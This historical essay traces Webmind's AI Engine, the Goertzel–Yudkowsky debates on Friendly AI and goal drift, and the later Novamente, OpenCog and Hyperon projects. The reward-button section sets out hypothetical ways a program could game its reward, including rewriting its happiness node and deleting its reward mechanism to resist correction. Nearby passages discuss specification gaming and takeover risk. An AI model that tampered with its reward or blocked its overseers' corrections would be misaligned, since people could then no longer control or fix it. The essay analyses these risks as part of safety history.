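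Goertzel was also confident because he expected the program to grow up serving people, learn from human teachers and depend on their happiness for its own. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, agreed that it would have to learn much of its morality from people, but thought that it also had to want to. He distinguished between making a particular decision correctly, being able to learn what is friendly, and having the goal of learning it. He thought the ability was probably harder to create than the goal, but anyone building a highly intelligent AI would have to solve the general problem of learning anyway, so only the goal was a problem specific to Friendly AI. A program could learn to predict very well what its teachers approved of and still have no reason to do it once they could no longer control it.

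Yudkowsky had made a related point on a mailing list in September 2000. If an AI keeps its motives only because it already has them, changes to them will build up. If it treats them as an attempt to describe something outside itself, it can recognize and correct a wrong motive. Similarly, someone who walks into a wall while following a bad map will correct the map only if they think of it as a description of the town rather than the definition of it.

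### Designing for the fast case

Yudkowsky's best argument did not require Goertzel to agree about speed. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he compared the problem to building a toll bridge. A careful investor assumes that half as many people as expected will use the bridge, while a careful engineer assumes that ten times as many will, most of them in 15-ton trucks. By the same reasoning, a forecaster may sensibly expect a slow rise, but a designer should prepare for a takeoff that lasts weeks or hours, with no human help and no second chance if something goes wrong.

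Yudkowsky supported this with a rough calculation. An AI that controls traffic affects the safety of a few million people, while an AI with advanced technology of its own could affect billions. A 0.1% chance of the second AI should therefore count about as much as the certainty of the first, since 0.1% of the world's six billion people is six million. He did not treat the calculation as decisive, but he thought it showed why a designer should consider the stakes as well as the probabilities.

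The argument is strongest where the extra safety takes little effort. He thought this would often be the case, but acknowledged that a designer could assume conditions so bad that the problem became impossible. The company could barely get its engine to run. Making the engine's goals survive every possible revision would have been a large research project in itself, and nobody knew how to do it.

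The AI Engine's design also made Friendliness harder to achieve by Yudkowsky's standards. He wrote that evolving a diverse population of AI systems would make it substantially more difficult. Goertzel planned to evolve schemas, run some of the work on strangers' computers and release many Webminds that would compete and reproduce. When Atkins forwarded Goertzel's message of 1 October to another list, he remarked that the Singularity Institute had no plans to use evolutionary programming.

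Goertzel nevertheless admired the book. In an endorsement he signed as chief technology officer of Webmind, he called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. The book's first complete version came out in June 2001, more than two months after the company closed.

### What would happen to the reward button?

The company had defined Baby Webmind's happiness in terms of happy people, interesting discoveries and clicks on the reward button. A very capable program could score well on all three without doing anything its teachers wanted:

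- It could run the code behind the reward button itself. A teacher might click ten times an hour, while a program could run the code thousands of times a second.
- It could enter cheerful moods in the part of the interface where teachers recorded their feelings.
- It could fill its memory with trivial discoveries, if its test for "interesting" allowed them.
- Once it could rewrite its own code, it could set the happiness node to its highest value and leave it there.

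Whether the program would do any of these things depends on how it chose its actions. If it chose whatever would raise the number in its happiness node, tampering would be by far the best plan. Tampering would achieve nothing if the program's goal was to make people happy and the number was only a measure of that. Goertzel wrote that the program's main goal was to be happy "as defined by its happiness FeelingNode", which is closer to the first case.

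His plan to change the definition by hand would also have become harder to carry out. If the program predicted that its teachers would stop counting clicks, and judged that change by its current definition of happiness, it would predict losing most of its happiness and so have a reason to prevent the change.

In December 2002, a contributor to *FAI and SSSM*, a discussion on SL4, pointed out another way such a system could fail. A simple system of reward and punishment would "short out" as soon as it could modify itself. Suppose clicks have taught a program to tidy files. More clicks might teach it to do something else, leaving the files untidy. The reward mechanism can only interfere with the program's current goal, so the program deletes it. Its teachers can then no longer correct its goals, and any mistakes in them remain.

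Another contributor saw this as an advantage, because a system that refused to change its values could serve human happiness permanently. He noted that Goertzel had raised the opposite objection, that values might drift.

Even a permanent goal of making people happy would have to specify what counts as happiness. In May 2003 Yudkowsky criticized a proposal by Bill Hibbard, another participant in these discussions, to train an AI to recognize happiness from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy this goal with drugs, or with vast numbers of tiny mannequins. The training would seem to work until the AI was powerful enough to replace people. Baby Webmind would have had less evidence of happiness than Hibbard's AI, since it learned how its teachers felt mainly from what they entered on a screen.

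### Goals that drift

Goertzel developed his objection while working on Novamente, the system that former Webmind staff began after the company closed. In *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002), he explained how to give Novamente something like the arrangement Yudkowsky wanted, with Friendliness above every other goal. The designers would keep sending activation to a node called MaximizeFriendliness and encourage the system to treat its other goals as ways of achieving that one.

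Goertzel doubted that the arrangement would last. If the system made a small mistake while rewriting itself and became slightly worse at judging what is friendly, it would use this poorer judgement to guide the next rewrite, which might make the judgement worse still. Yudkowsky thought that a system intelligent enough to redesign itself would make too few errors for this to matter, but Goertzel was not so sure.

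If each rewrite preserves 99% of the original goal and the errors compound, about 37% of the goal (0.99<sup>100</sup>) is left after 100 rewrites. The table shows how strongly this result depends on the accuracy of each step.

| Preserved at each rewrite | After 10 rewrites | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

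These figures assume that every error moves the goal further from the original. If errors of 1% are as likely to cancel as to add up, the typical error after 100 rewrites is only about 10%. The percentages are only an illustration, since nobody knows how to measure how much of a goal a mind has kept.

Goertzel considered giving the system a second goal of never letting its idea of Friendliness change much. He thought this would be very hard because a concept in such a system gets its meaning from its links to other concepts. The Friendliness node could look the same after a rewrite and still mean something different. For example, if the system had changed its idea of what harms a person, an unchanged rule against harming people would permit different actions.

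As a remedy, he suggested constant contact with people. Humans who talk to one another regularly tend to keep using concepts in the same way, and he hoped that a community of friendly humans would do the same for Novamente. He added that this was "not a demonstrable panacea".

Contact with people might help by limiting the error. Suppose people correct a tenth of the accumulated error after each rewrite, and the next rewrite adds another 1%. The total error will level off at about 10%, however many rewrites follow.

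But people need time to make corrections. A hundred rewrites would take more than eight years at one a month, but less than two hours at one a minute. Goertzel's remedy for drift therefore depended on the slow rise in intelligence that Yudkowsky had warned him not to assume. It also required the system to keep accepting correction from people much less intelligent than itself.

### Yudkowsky's replies

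By May 2002 Goertzel was comparing the problem to forecasting the weather. Scientists' intuitions about the stability of weather systems had proved unreliable, and he expected intuitions about goals to be no better. He thought nobody could really study the question until there were AI systems about as intelligent as chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky rejected the comparison in a reply to Goertzel on 3 May. He argued that a mind, unlike the weather, can care where it ends up, notice that it is changing, and decide whether it should. He also argued that someone who sees self-improvement as random drift will overlook the forces that make it non-random, and so will not be able to build a Friendly AI.

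This was a fair criticism of the compound-error calculation, which leaves out any attempt by the system to correct itself. But the criticism assumes that the designers have already given the system the ability and motive to do so, as they would have in the successful Friendly AI that Yudkowsky was describing. Goertzel was asking how anybody could know that they had built one.

In an essay that month, Goertzel (2002) considered which values would be most likely to last. In the psynet model, the higher levels of a mind's dual network are more abstract than the lower ones. Goertzel thought Yudkowsky had reversed this order by putting friendliness to humans, a rather specific value, at the top. He thought self-modification would soon rearrange such a system into a more natural form, with unpredictable results.

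He preferred to put abstract values at the top and divided them by how easily a programmer could build them in:

- **Easy values** included creating new patterns, knowing a diverse set of patterns, preserving patterns that had been useful, and keeping the system itself healthy. Novamente could measure these from the start.
- **Hard values** concerned life and happiness. The system would first have to learn what these were, and teachers would then reward it in their presence.

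"Be good to humans" would be a more specific rule, which the system would learn from the others. Goertzel expected the easy values to survive best, but he thought the hard ones had "at least a prayer of survival".

By this account, however, the values most likely to last are those that have least to do with people. A system could discover patterns, keep a diverse collection of them and look after itself on a planet with no humans. Goertzel recognized part of the problem. He wrote that such a system might become superhumanly intelligent in mathematics or astronomy without ever learning to tell whether a person was happy. He wanted future systems to value human beings greatly, but admitted that his approach could not guarantee that they would.

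In *Ben's _Thoughts on AI Morality_*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied on 6 May that the essay confused a hierarchy of categories with a hierarchy of goals. "Furniture" is a more abstract category than "chair", but that does not make furniture a more important goal. People usually have goals at a middle level, where they can easily picture what they want. They can picture a chair and sit on it, but they cannot picture furniture in general. Yudkowsky saw no reason why an AI could not keep a goal at that level, or an abstract goal tied to concrete experience.

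His objection removes Goertzel's main reason for thinking Friendliness could not stay at the top, but it does not show that Friendliness would stay there. Goertzel wrote that nobody had the scientific or mathematical tools to estimate the chances, but he guessed that Yudkowsky's approach was extremely likely to fail. Yudkowsky apparently thought failure was fairly unlikely.

### Goertzel's later views

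In May 2003 Goertzel wrote that the most important division in these arguments was between people who thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely and people who expected true AI to arrive gradually. He later became more hopeful about the risk that an AI's goals would drift as it modified itself. Goertzel (2008) used a mathematical analysis, which he called semi-rigorous at best, to suggest that desirable goals might plausibly survive repeated modification. He still considered it an open question how serious the problem was.

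His best-known statement came two years later, when he was an adviser to the Singularity Institute, after its supporters had criticized a post about his own AI project. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) explained where he disagreed with the institute. The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who built advanced AI without a provably safe design would very probably cause human extinction.

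*Goertzel on Friendly AI*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the four claims Goertzel found behind this idea. He thought it reasonably plausible that a mind picked at random would be unfriendly. He was much less convinced that human-like values would quickly change into something dangerous, since human values already took many forms and seemed fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a gradual approach to the level of a highly intelligent human. He did not accept that a takeoff without a proof of safety would probably lead to an AI with no respect for people's right to exist. He wrote that showing a disaster was possible was very different from showing it was likely.

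He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe, partly because "friendliness" was hard to define. He proposed to build early systems and study their ethics by experiment, which was consistent with what he had said about chimpanzee-level AI in 2002. But his confidence in robust values was inconsistent with his expectation that year that specific rules such as "be good to humans" would be especially likely to drift. That earlier view supports the claim he was now disputing.

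Hanson agreed with Goertzel that a sudden takeover by one unnoticed machine was unlikely. But he thought uncontrolled competition was bound to eventually produce creatures with different values from ours, whose behaviour we would dislike. Goertzel had predicted something similar in January 2001, when he wrote about AI systems that competed for resources and lost interest in humans.

Some people who did take the Scary Idea seriously later read Goertzel's account of how close the AI Engine had been to completion. One of them joked that Goertzel must have caused the stock market crash of 2000. If a finished engine would have killed everyone, anyone alive to discuss it had to be living in a world where something had stopped the company. The joke depends on the engine really being "¾ finished". But the program was too slow to learn what "put", "two" and "new" meant, so it could not have redesigned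 itself, and the crash probably didn't prevent a catastrophe.

In 2012 Goertzel tried to find common ground with Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012) began with points on which they agreed, including that humanity was on a risky course. A month later, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argued that no method was likely to guarantee a friendly AI, but that developers could still improve the odds.

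Goertzel (2020) returned to the mathematics of goal drift and called his conclusion interesting but not entirely reassuring. He thought an extremely powerful mind, produced by many rounds of self-modification, might keep its goals roughly the same in spirit. But he knew of no reason to think that a system with humanlike goals would avoid radical changes to them as it modified itself. He expected the process to begin with humanlike systems, so the goals people had taught them might be lost before any system became powerful enough to keep its goals stable.

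## What the staff built afterwards

When the company closed, several of its groups tried to become separate companies. The New Zealand office planned to rebuild the document classifier and sell it. The Market Predictor's hedge fund already had its own investors. According to Goertzel, some of the business staff talked about starting a firm to connect AI software to customers' computer systems. One programmer went home to Bulgaria, where he expected to build a thinking machine by himself in three months. A handful of Americans and a few dozen Brazilians kept working on the AI Engine without pay.

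Nothing has been found about what later happened to the New Zealand venture, the business staff's firm or the Bulgarian machine. There is more information about the Market Predictor and the AI team.

### Who owned the code

Webmind's closing notice stated that the company expected to file for Chapter 7 bankruptcy. In June, Goertzel (2001), in *Cognitive Bioscience*, told a mailing list that it was instead preparing to file under Chapter 11, which lets a company reorganize or sell its assets under a court-approved plan. He wrote that Siciliano and a large firm, which he did not name, would bid for Webmind's software and designs, and he thought other bidders were unlikely.

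The engineers would therefore not own the program they had written. They were negotiating to give the new owners a share of their next company in return for free use of Webmind's code and designs. The outcome of the sale and these talks is unknown. The team needed the designs more than the code, because it was already writing a new program.

The Market Predictor was also going to the new owners, and Goertzel expected to have little more to do with it. By June 2001 it had an 11-month record of "paper trading", making forecasts in real time without anyone staking money, but Goertzel did not report the result. Paper trading is a much fairer test than the company's earlier simulations on past prices. If the system made one forecast a day, it made about 230, enough to distinguish a hit rate of 57% from luck, and easily enough to distinguish the 81% in the white paper.

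He also wrote that the company "mothballed" its prediction technology after turning to internet products in 1999, although the closing notice described a profitable hedge fund. The statements could both be true if the fund was small and recent. According to *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021), Advanced Prediction Corp. later used the Market Predictor, and he and Pazer received a patent on the method.

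### From stock prices to genes

The AI team's first plan for earning a living was Cognitive Bioscience, a company that would sell software for analysing biological data. About a dozen former Webmind staff were involved, led by Goertzel, Pennachin and Bugaj. The software, Biomind, would be a new program, written mostly in C, that used the AI Engine's main algorithms.

It would start with data from microarrays, devices that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. A biologist with measurements from 50 patients and 50 healthy people might want to know which combinations of genes distinguish the two groups. Goertzel thought this would also be a good world for a young AI to learn about, because the data was plentiful and varied, and understanding most of it did not require human senses or common sense. He planned to add conversation in mid-2002, by which time his "baby AI" would know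 a lot about genes and proteins. The biological data answered the objection that Baby Webmind's world was not rich enough, but a program that knew only about proteins would have understood houses and food no better than Baby Webmind did.

Goertzel asked for $1 million and forecast a profit within about a year of getting it, with revenue of $20 million to $80 million or more in 2003. To begin with, he wanted $100,000 to pay six Brazilian engineers for six months, or about $2,800 a month each. He estimated that labour in Brazil cost roughly a third as much as in the United States.

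The venture became Biomind LLC. It still had no funding when Goertzel updated his résumé in about 2002, but it eventually raised more than $400,000 from private investors. Goertzel describes a team of seven programmers and biologists and one salesperson. They sold a product called ArrayGenius to customers including the US National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

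These sales show that people who had worked on the AI Engine could make useful software for specialists. The CV's scientific claims call for more caution. It credits Biomind with discovering "the genetic cause for Parkinson's Disease" and the genetic basis of chronic fatigue syndrome, but neither illness has a single established genetic cause.

### Starting again with eight people

The team's longer-term project was Novamente. The name is Portuguese for "again" and, when split in two, means "new mind". Novamente LLC dates from 2001 and owned the new code.

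Goertzel's estimates of progress fell as the work went on. In April 2001 he called the AI Engine three-quarters finished. In June he wrote that three people had completed about a third of the new version in two months. In February 2002 he put the finished share at about 20% (Goertzel, 2002, *New Novamente team members sought*). The last two figures may not measure the same thing, because the team had by then rethought the whole design. But if the design needed that much rethinking within a year, "¾ finished" was not a reliable measure of how close the original engine had been to working.

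The few dozen unpaid volunteers of April 2001 had become a team of eight, with two in Albuquerque, one in New York and five in Brazil. There was no money for new salaries, so Goertzel offered recruits shares in Novamente LLC. He now thought that Webmind's AI team of about 45 had been too big. He expected the team of eight to finish and test Novamente in three to five years, or in one or two years with another five to ten "excellent people".

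He expected the work to take 24 to 40 person-years with the small team, or 13 to 36 with the larger one. The larger team could need less because the existing eight also spent time on commercial data analysis. Even 40 person-years is far less than Webmind had already spent, since 45 people for three years would be 135 person-years.

Joining the project was difficult. Several people had tried in the previous year, and only one had partly succeeded. A newcomer had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, then spend about two months reading. Goertzel admitted that nobody outside the project, including former Webmind staff, knew enough to assess the design. He kept the code secret because he thought commercial investors preferred it, and because running an open project would take time the team did not have.

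### Who paid for it

Goertzel's own salary came from a one-year research fellowship at the University of New Mexico, which he began in September 2001. It was funded by a foundation belonging to Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who went to jail in Florida in 2008 for soliciting a minor for prostitution. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, an undated statement written after the release of Epstein's e-mails, Goertzel confirms that the grant was about $100,000, including the university's overheads. The money went to the university, not to Novamente, but it let the project's leader keep working on AI.

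The statement puts Epstein's total funding for Goertzel's projects at about $360,000 over roughly 17 years. Goertzel writes that about $100,000 of this came after the 2008 sentencing and the rest before, but his own year-by-year list shows $100,000 before and about $260,000 after. He writes that he believed Epstein's account of the case without checking it, and that he regrets taking the money.

Novamente LLC relied mainly on contracts for income. Goertzel lists more than 20, including language software for US Army intelligence and virtual dogs for the Electric Sheep Company, which built things for online virtual worlds. By 2008 Novamente had more than 20 people, according to Conscious Robots' profile *Ben Goertzel* (2008). Pennachin, who had meanwhile founded and run the Brazilian consulting firm Vetta Technologies, was chief technology officer of both Novamente and Biomind, according to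 the editor biographies in Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence*.

One contract was for StockMood.com, which judged whether financial news was positive or negative, much as Webmind's NewsCruncher had been meant to judge messages about shares. StockMood.com won an award at a technology event in 2008. After the markets crashed, Goertzel and his colleagues closed it because they expected the mood to be uniformly bad for some time.

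### What Novamente kept and what it changed

Novamente kept the AI Engine's network of knowledge but organized the work on it differently.

| | AI Engine | Novamente |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Nodes and links with truth values | The same |
| Attention | Importance decides what gets processor time | The same principle |
| Control | Each actor carries out its own functions | Separate processes work through the network |
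| Logic | Rules derived from NARS, with a probabilistic alternative | Probabilistic Term Logic |
| Learned procedures | Schemas, found by evolution and inference | Also evolved, using combinatory logic |
| Programming language | Java, with a late rewrite of the core in C | C and C++ |

The main thing the team dropped was the framework of independent agents. Goertzel told investors that building the engine on this framework in Java had been a bad mistake, because it never ran fast enough and Java had improved more slowly than the team expected. One of the original reasons for choosing Java was that the same actors could run on almost anybody's computer, but in 2002 Novamente ran only on Linux, and the team had no immediate plans to change that.

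Combinatory logic addressed a problem with evolving programs. Suppose one program stores a file's name in *x*, then moves the file named in *x*. If crossover copies only the second step into another program, *x* has no value there and the new program fails. Combinatory logic builds programs without named variables, so crossover cannot break them in this way. Goertzel hoped that this would make it practical to evolve recursive programs, which call themselves and are especially easy to break.

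### One belief in two designs

Both systems would have stored the belief "birds fly" in much the same way, as a link with a truth value between a "bird" node and a "flying thing" node. Suppose each also stores the belief that flying things can fall.

In the AI Engine, the bird node was a small active program. When it was important enough to get a turn on the processor, it passed on activation, updated its links and searched for conclusions. If the "flying thing" node was on another machine, the two nodes had to exchange messages before the system could connect birds with falling.

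A Novamente node did nothing until a separate process acted on it. Judging by a 2023 account by Goertzel and colleagues, an inference process would pick an important link, find another that shared a node with it, apply a rule and store the conclusion. It would repeat this with many more links before another process, such as the one that updated importance, took over.

The second method suits an ordinary processor much better, but it is further from Peirce's law of mind, because a memory in Novamente stayed unchanged until a process fetched it. The team could still hope that a self-organizing mind would emerge from the network, but it no longer designed the software to resemble one.

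The logic differed too. Probabilistic Term Logic grew into a system called Probabilistic Logic Networks, which Goertzel and three co-authors published as a book in 2008. Its basic rule for deduction comes from elementary probability theory. The chance that a bird can fall is:

(chance that it flies × chance that a flying thing can fall) + (chance that it does not fly × chance that a non-flying thing can fall)

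The earlier example had nine birds in ten flying and three flying things in four able to fall. Suppose that the system also estimates that 10% of all things fly and that 30% of all things can fall. The share of non-flying things that can fall is then (0.30 − 0.10 × 0.75) ÷ 0.90 = 0.25, and the result for birds is:

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70

Wang's 2001 formula gave 0.69, so the choice of logic makes almost no difference here, but it matters more for penguins. If no penguin flies, the probability rule treats penguins as typical non-flying things and gives a 25% chance that they can fall. Wang's formula gives a frequency of 0, with a confidence of about 0.55 if the system has data on ten penguins. His later version of the rule gives a confidence of 0, so the system draws no conclusion.

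That last answer is the most sensible, since knowing that penguins don't fly is no evidence about whether they fall. The probability rule gives a usable guess instead, but it also needs the overall shares of things that fly and things that fall. Wang had designed his logic for systems with little knowledge, which may have no good estimate of either.

### OpenCog

In January 2008 Novamente's code became the starting point for OpenCog, an open-source project that anyone could join. This reversed Goertzel's 2002 policy. The Singularity Institute sponsored several of the first researchers and engineers, and Google paid students to contribute through its Summer of Code programme.

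OpenCog's central store, the AtomSpace, held a network of nodes and links with truth values. Developers built a probabilistic reasoner, a system for evolving short programs and a system for allocating attention around it. Each has a clear predecessor in the AI Engine. Since Goertzel and Pennachin were the chief architects of Novamente, the clearest line of descent from Webmind runs through Novamente to OpenCog.

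Developers used the software to control virtual pets, video game characters and robots. This gave it a body in a world that people could share with it, which Baby Webmind had lacked. Between 2010 and 2016, three Hong Kong government grants each paid for six or seven programmers. About $100,000 of the money Epstein gave later went towards the private funding that such grants required.

The best-known robot was Sophia, made by Hanson Robotics, where Goertzel was chief scientist from 2014. It gave interviews and speeches, but its software combined OpenCog with prepared scripts and a chat program, so its fluent answers were poor evidence of what OpenCog could do. Several AI researchers dismissed the robot as a publicity stunt.

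### Hyperon

OpenCog Hyperon is mostly a ground-up rewrite of OpenCog. It keeps similar ideas about how a mind works but changes the mathematics and the software, according to the 2023 introduction by Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues. Hyperon has its own programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are stored in the same kind of network as the system's knowledge. A program can therefore examine and change other programs, or itself, with the same operations it uses on facts. This serves Goertzel's old aim of building a mind that can reason about its own code.

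The introduction also connected Hyperon to SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services that Goertzel founded in 2017. The marketplace uses a blockchain, a shared record that no single organization controls. It resembles his 2001 plan for an internet of rented minds, but the decentralization is now among services rather than among the actors inside a single mind.

In his statement about Epstein, evidently from late 2025 or early 2026, Goertzel names Hyperon among the AGI projects he has led but reports no result from it. He also writes that Epstein was keen on IQ tests for AI, and that he himself devised a way to give AI systems and robots versions of children's tests, which nobody funded. He says modern large language models would pass these tests, though he insists they are not yet AGI, and he does not claim that Hyperon would pass. After more than two decades of redesign, the line that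 began with the AI Engine has produced usable software and a continuing research programme, but no public demonstration of the general intelligence it was meant to achieve.

### How AGI got its name

Webmind also had an influence through Shane Legg. In about 2002 Goertzel and Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on ambitious approaches to AI, provisionally titled *Real AI*. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he thought this title too controversial and e-mailed friends for a better one. Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but preferred it to the alternatives, and the book appeared under that title in 2005.

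Goertzel had considered "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used for much the same idea. But its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an unfair name for programs such as Deep Blue, which was very strong at chess. Philosophers also used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines that behave intelligently really have minds. "General intelligence" had the advantage that psychologists already used it for what IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel's main reservation was that no real system could be completely general.

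Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase before Legg did, in a 1997 article about future technology and its risks. Goertzel learned of the article only some years later. 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk* is therefore wrong to credit Legg with coining the phrase, though he seems to have arrived at it independently. Goertzel did much to spread it.

As part of the same effort, Goertzel also chaired a workshop on AGI in Maryland in 2006 and helped organize the first full conference in Memphis in 2008. The conference became annual, and Wang co-edited the 2016 proceedings. Webmind had published very little itself, and the conferences gave researchers who shared its ambition a place to publish.

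### From Webmind to DeepMind

In February 2002 Goertzel named Legg, Yudkowsky and Voss among people moving in roughly the same direction as Novamente, though he thought his own project was considerably further along. Legg went on to study under Marcus Hutter, who was developing a mathematical theory of general intelligence. Legg completed his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, which Google later bought.

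Legg worked on a project aiming at general intelligence at Webmind a decade before DeepMind, but this does not show that DeepMind's methods came from there. DeepMind became known for neural networks that learned to play video games from the screen image and the score, without a network of concepts or a hand-designed logic. The plan for Baby Webmind also included rewarding the program for doing well, but researchers had been studying that kind of learning long before either company existed.

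The definition of intelligence is a more plausible case of influence. Goertzel had defined it as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment. Legg and Hutter later defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They knew Goertzel's version, because they included it in a collection of more than 70 definitions. But several others in the collection were also similar to theirs, so the resemblance does not prove that they took the idea from him.

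They also added a mathematical measure of intelligence, which Webmind had lacked. It scores an agent in every environment a computer could simulate, then adds up the scores, giving more weight to simpler environments. If the shortest program that produces an environment is 10 bits long, for example, its weight is 2<sup>−10</sup>, or about 0.001. Nobody can calculate the total exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program, so Webmind's investors could not have used even this measure to determine the AI Engine's progress.
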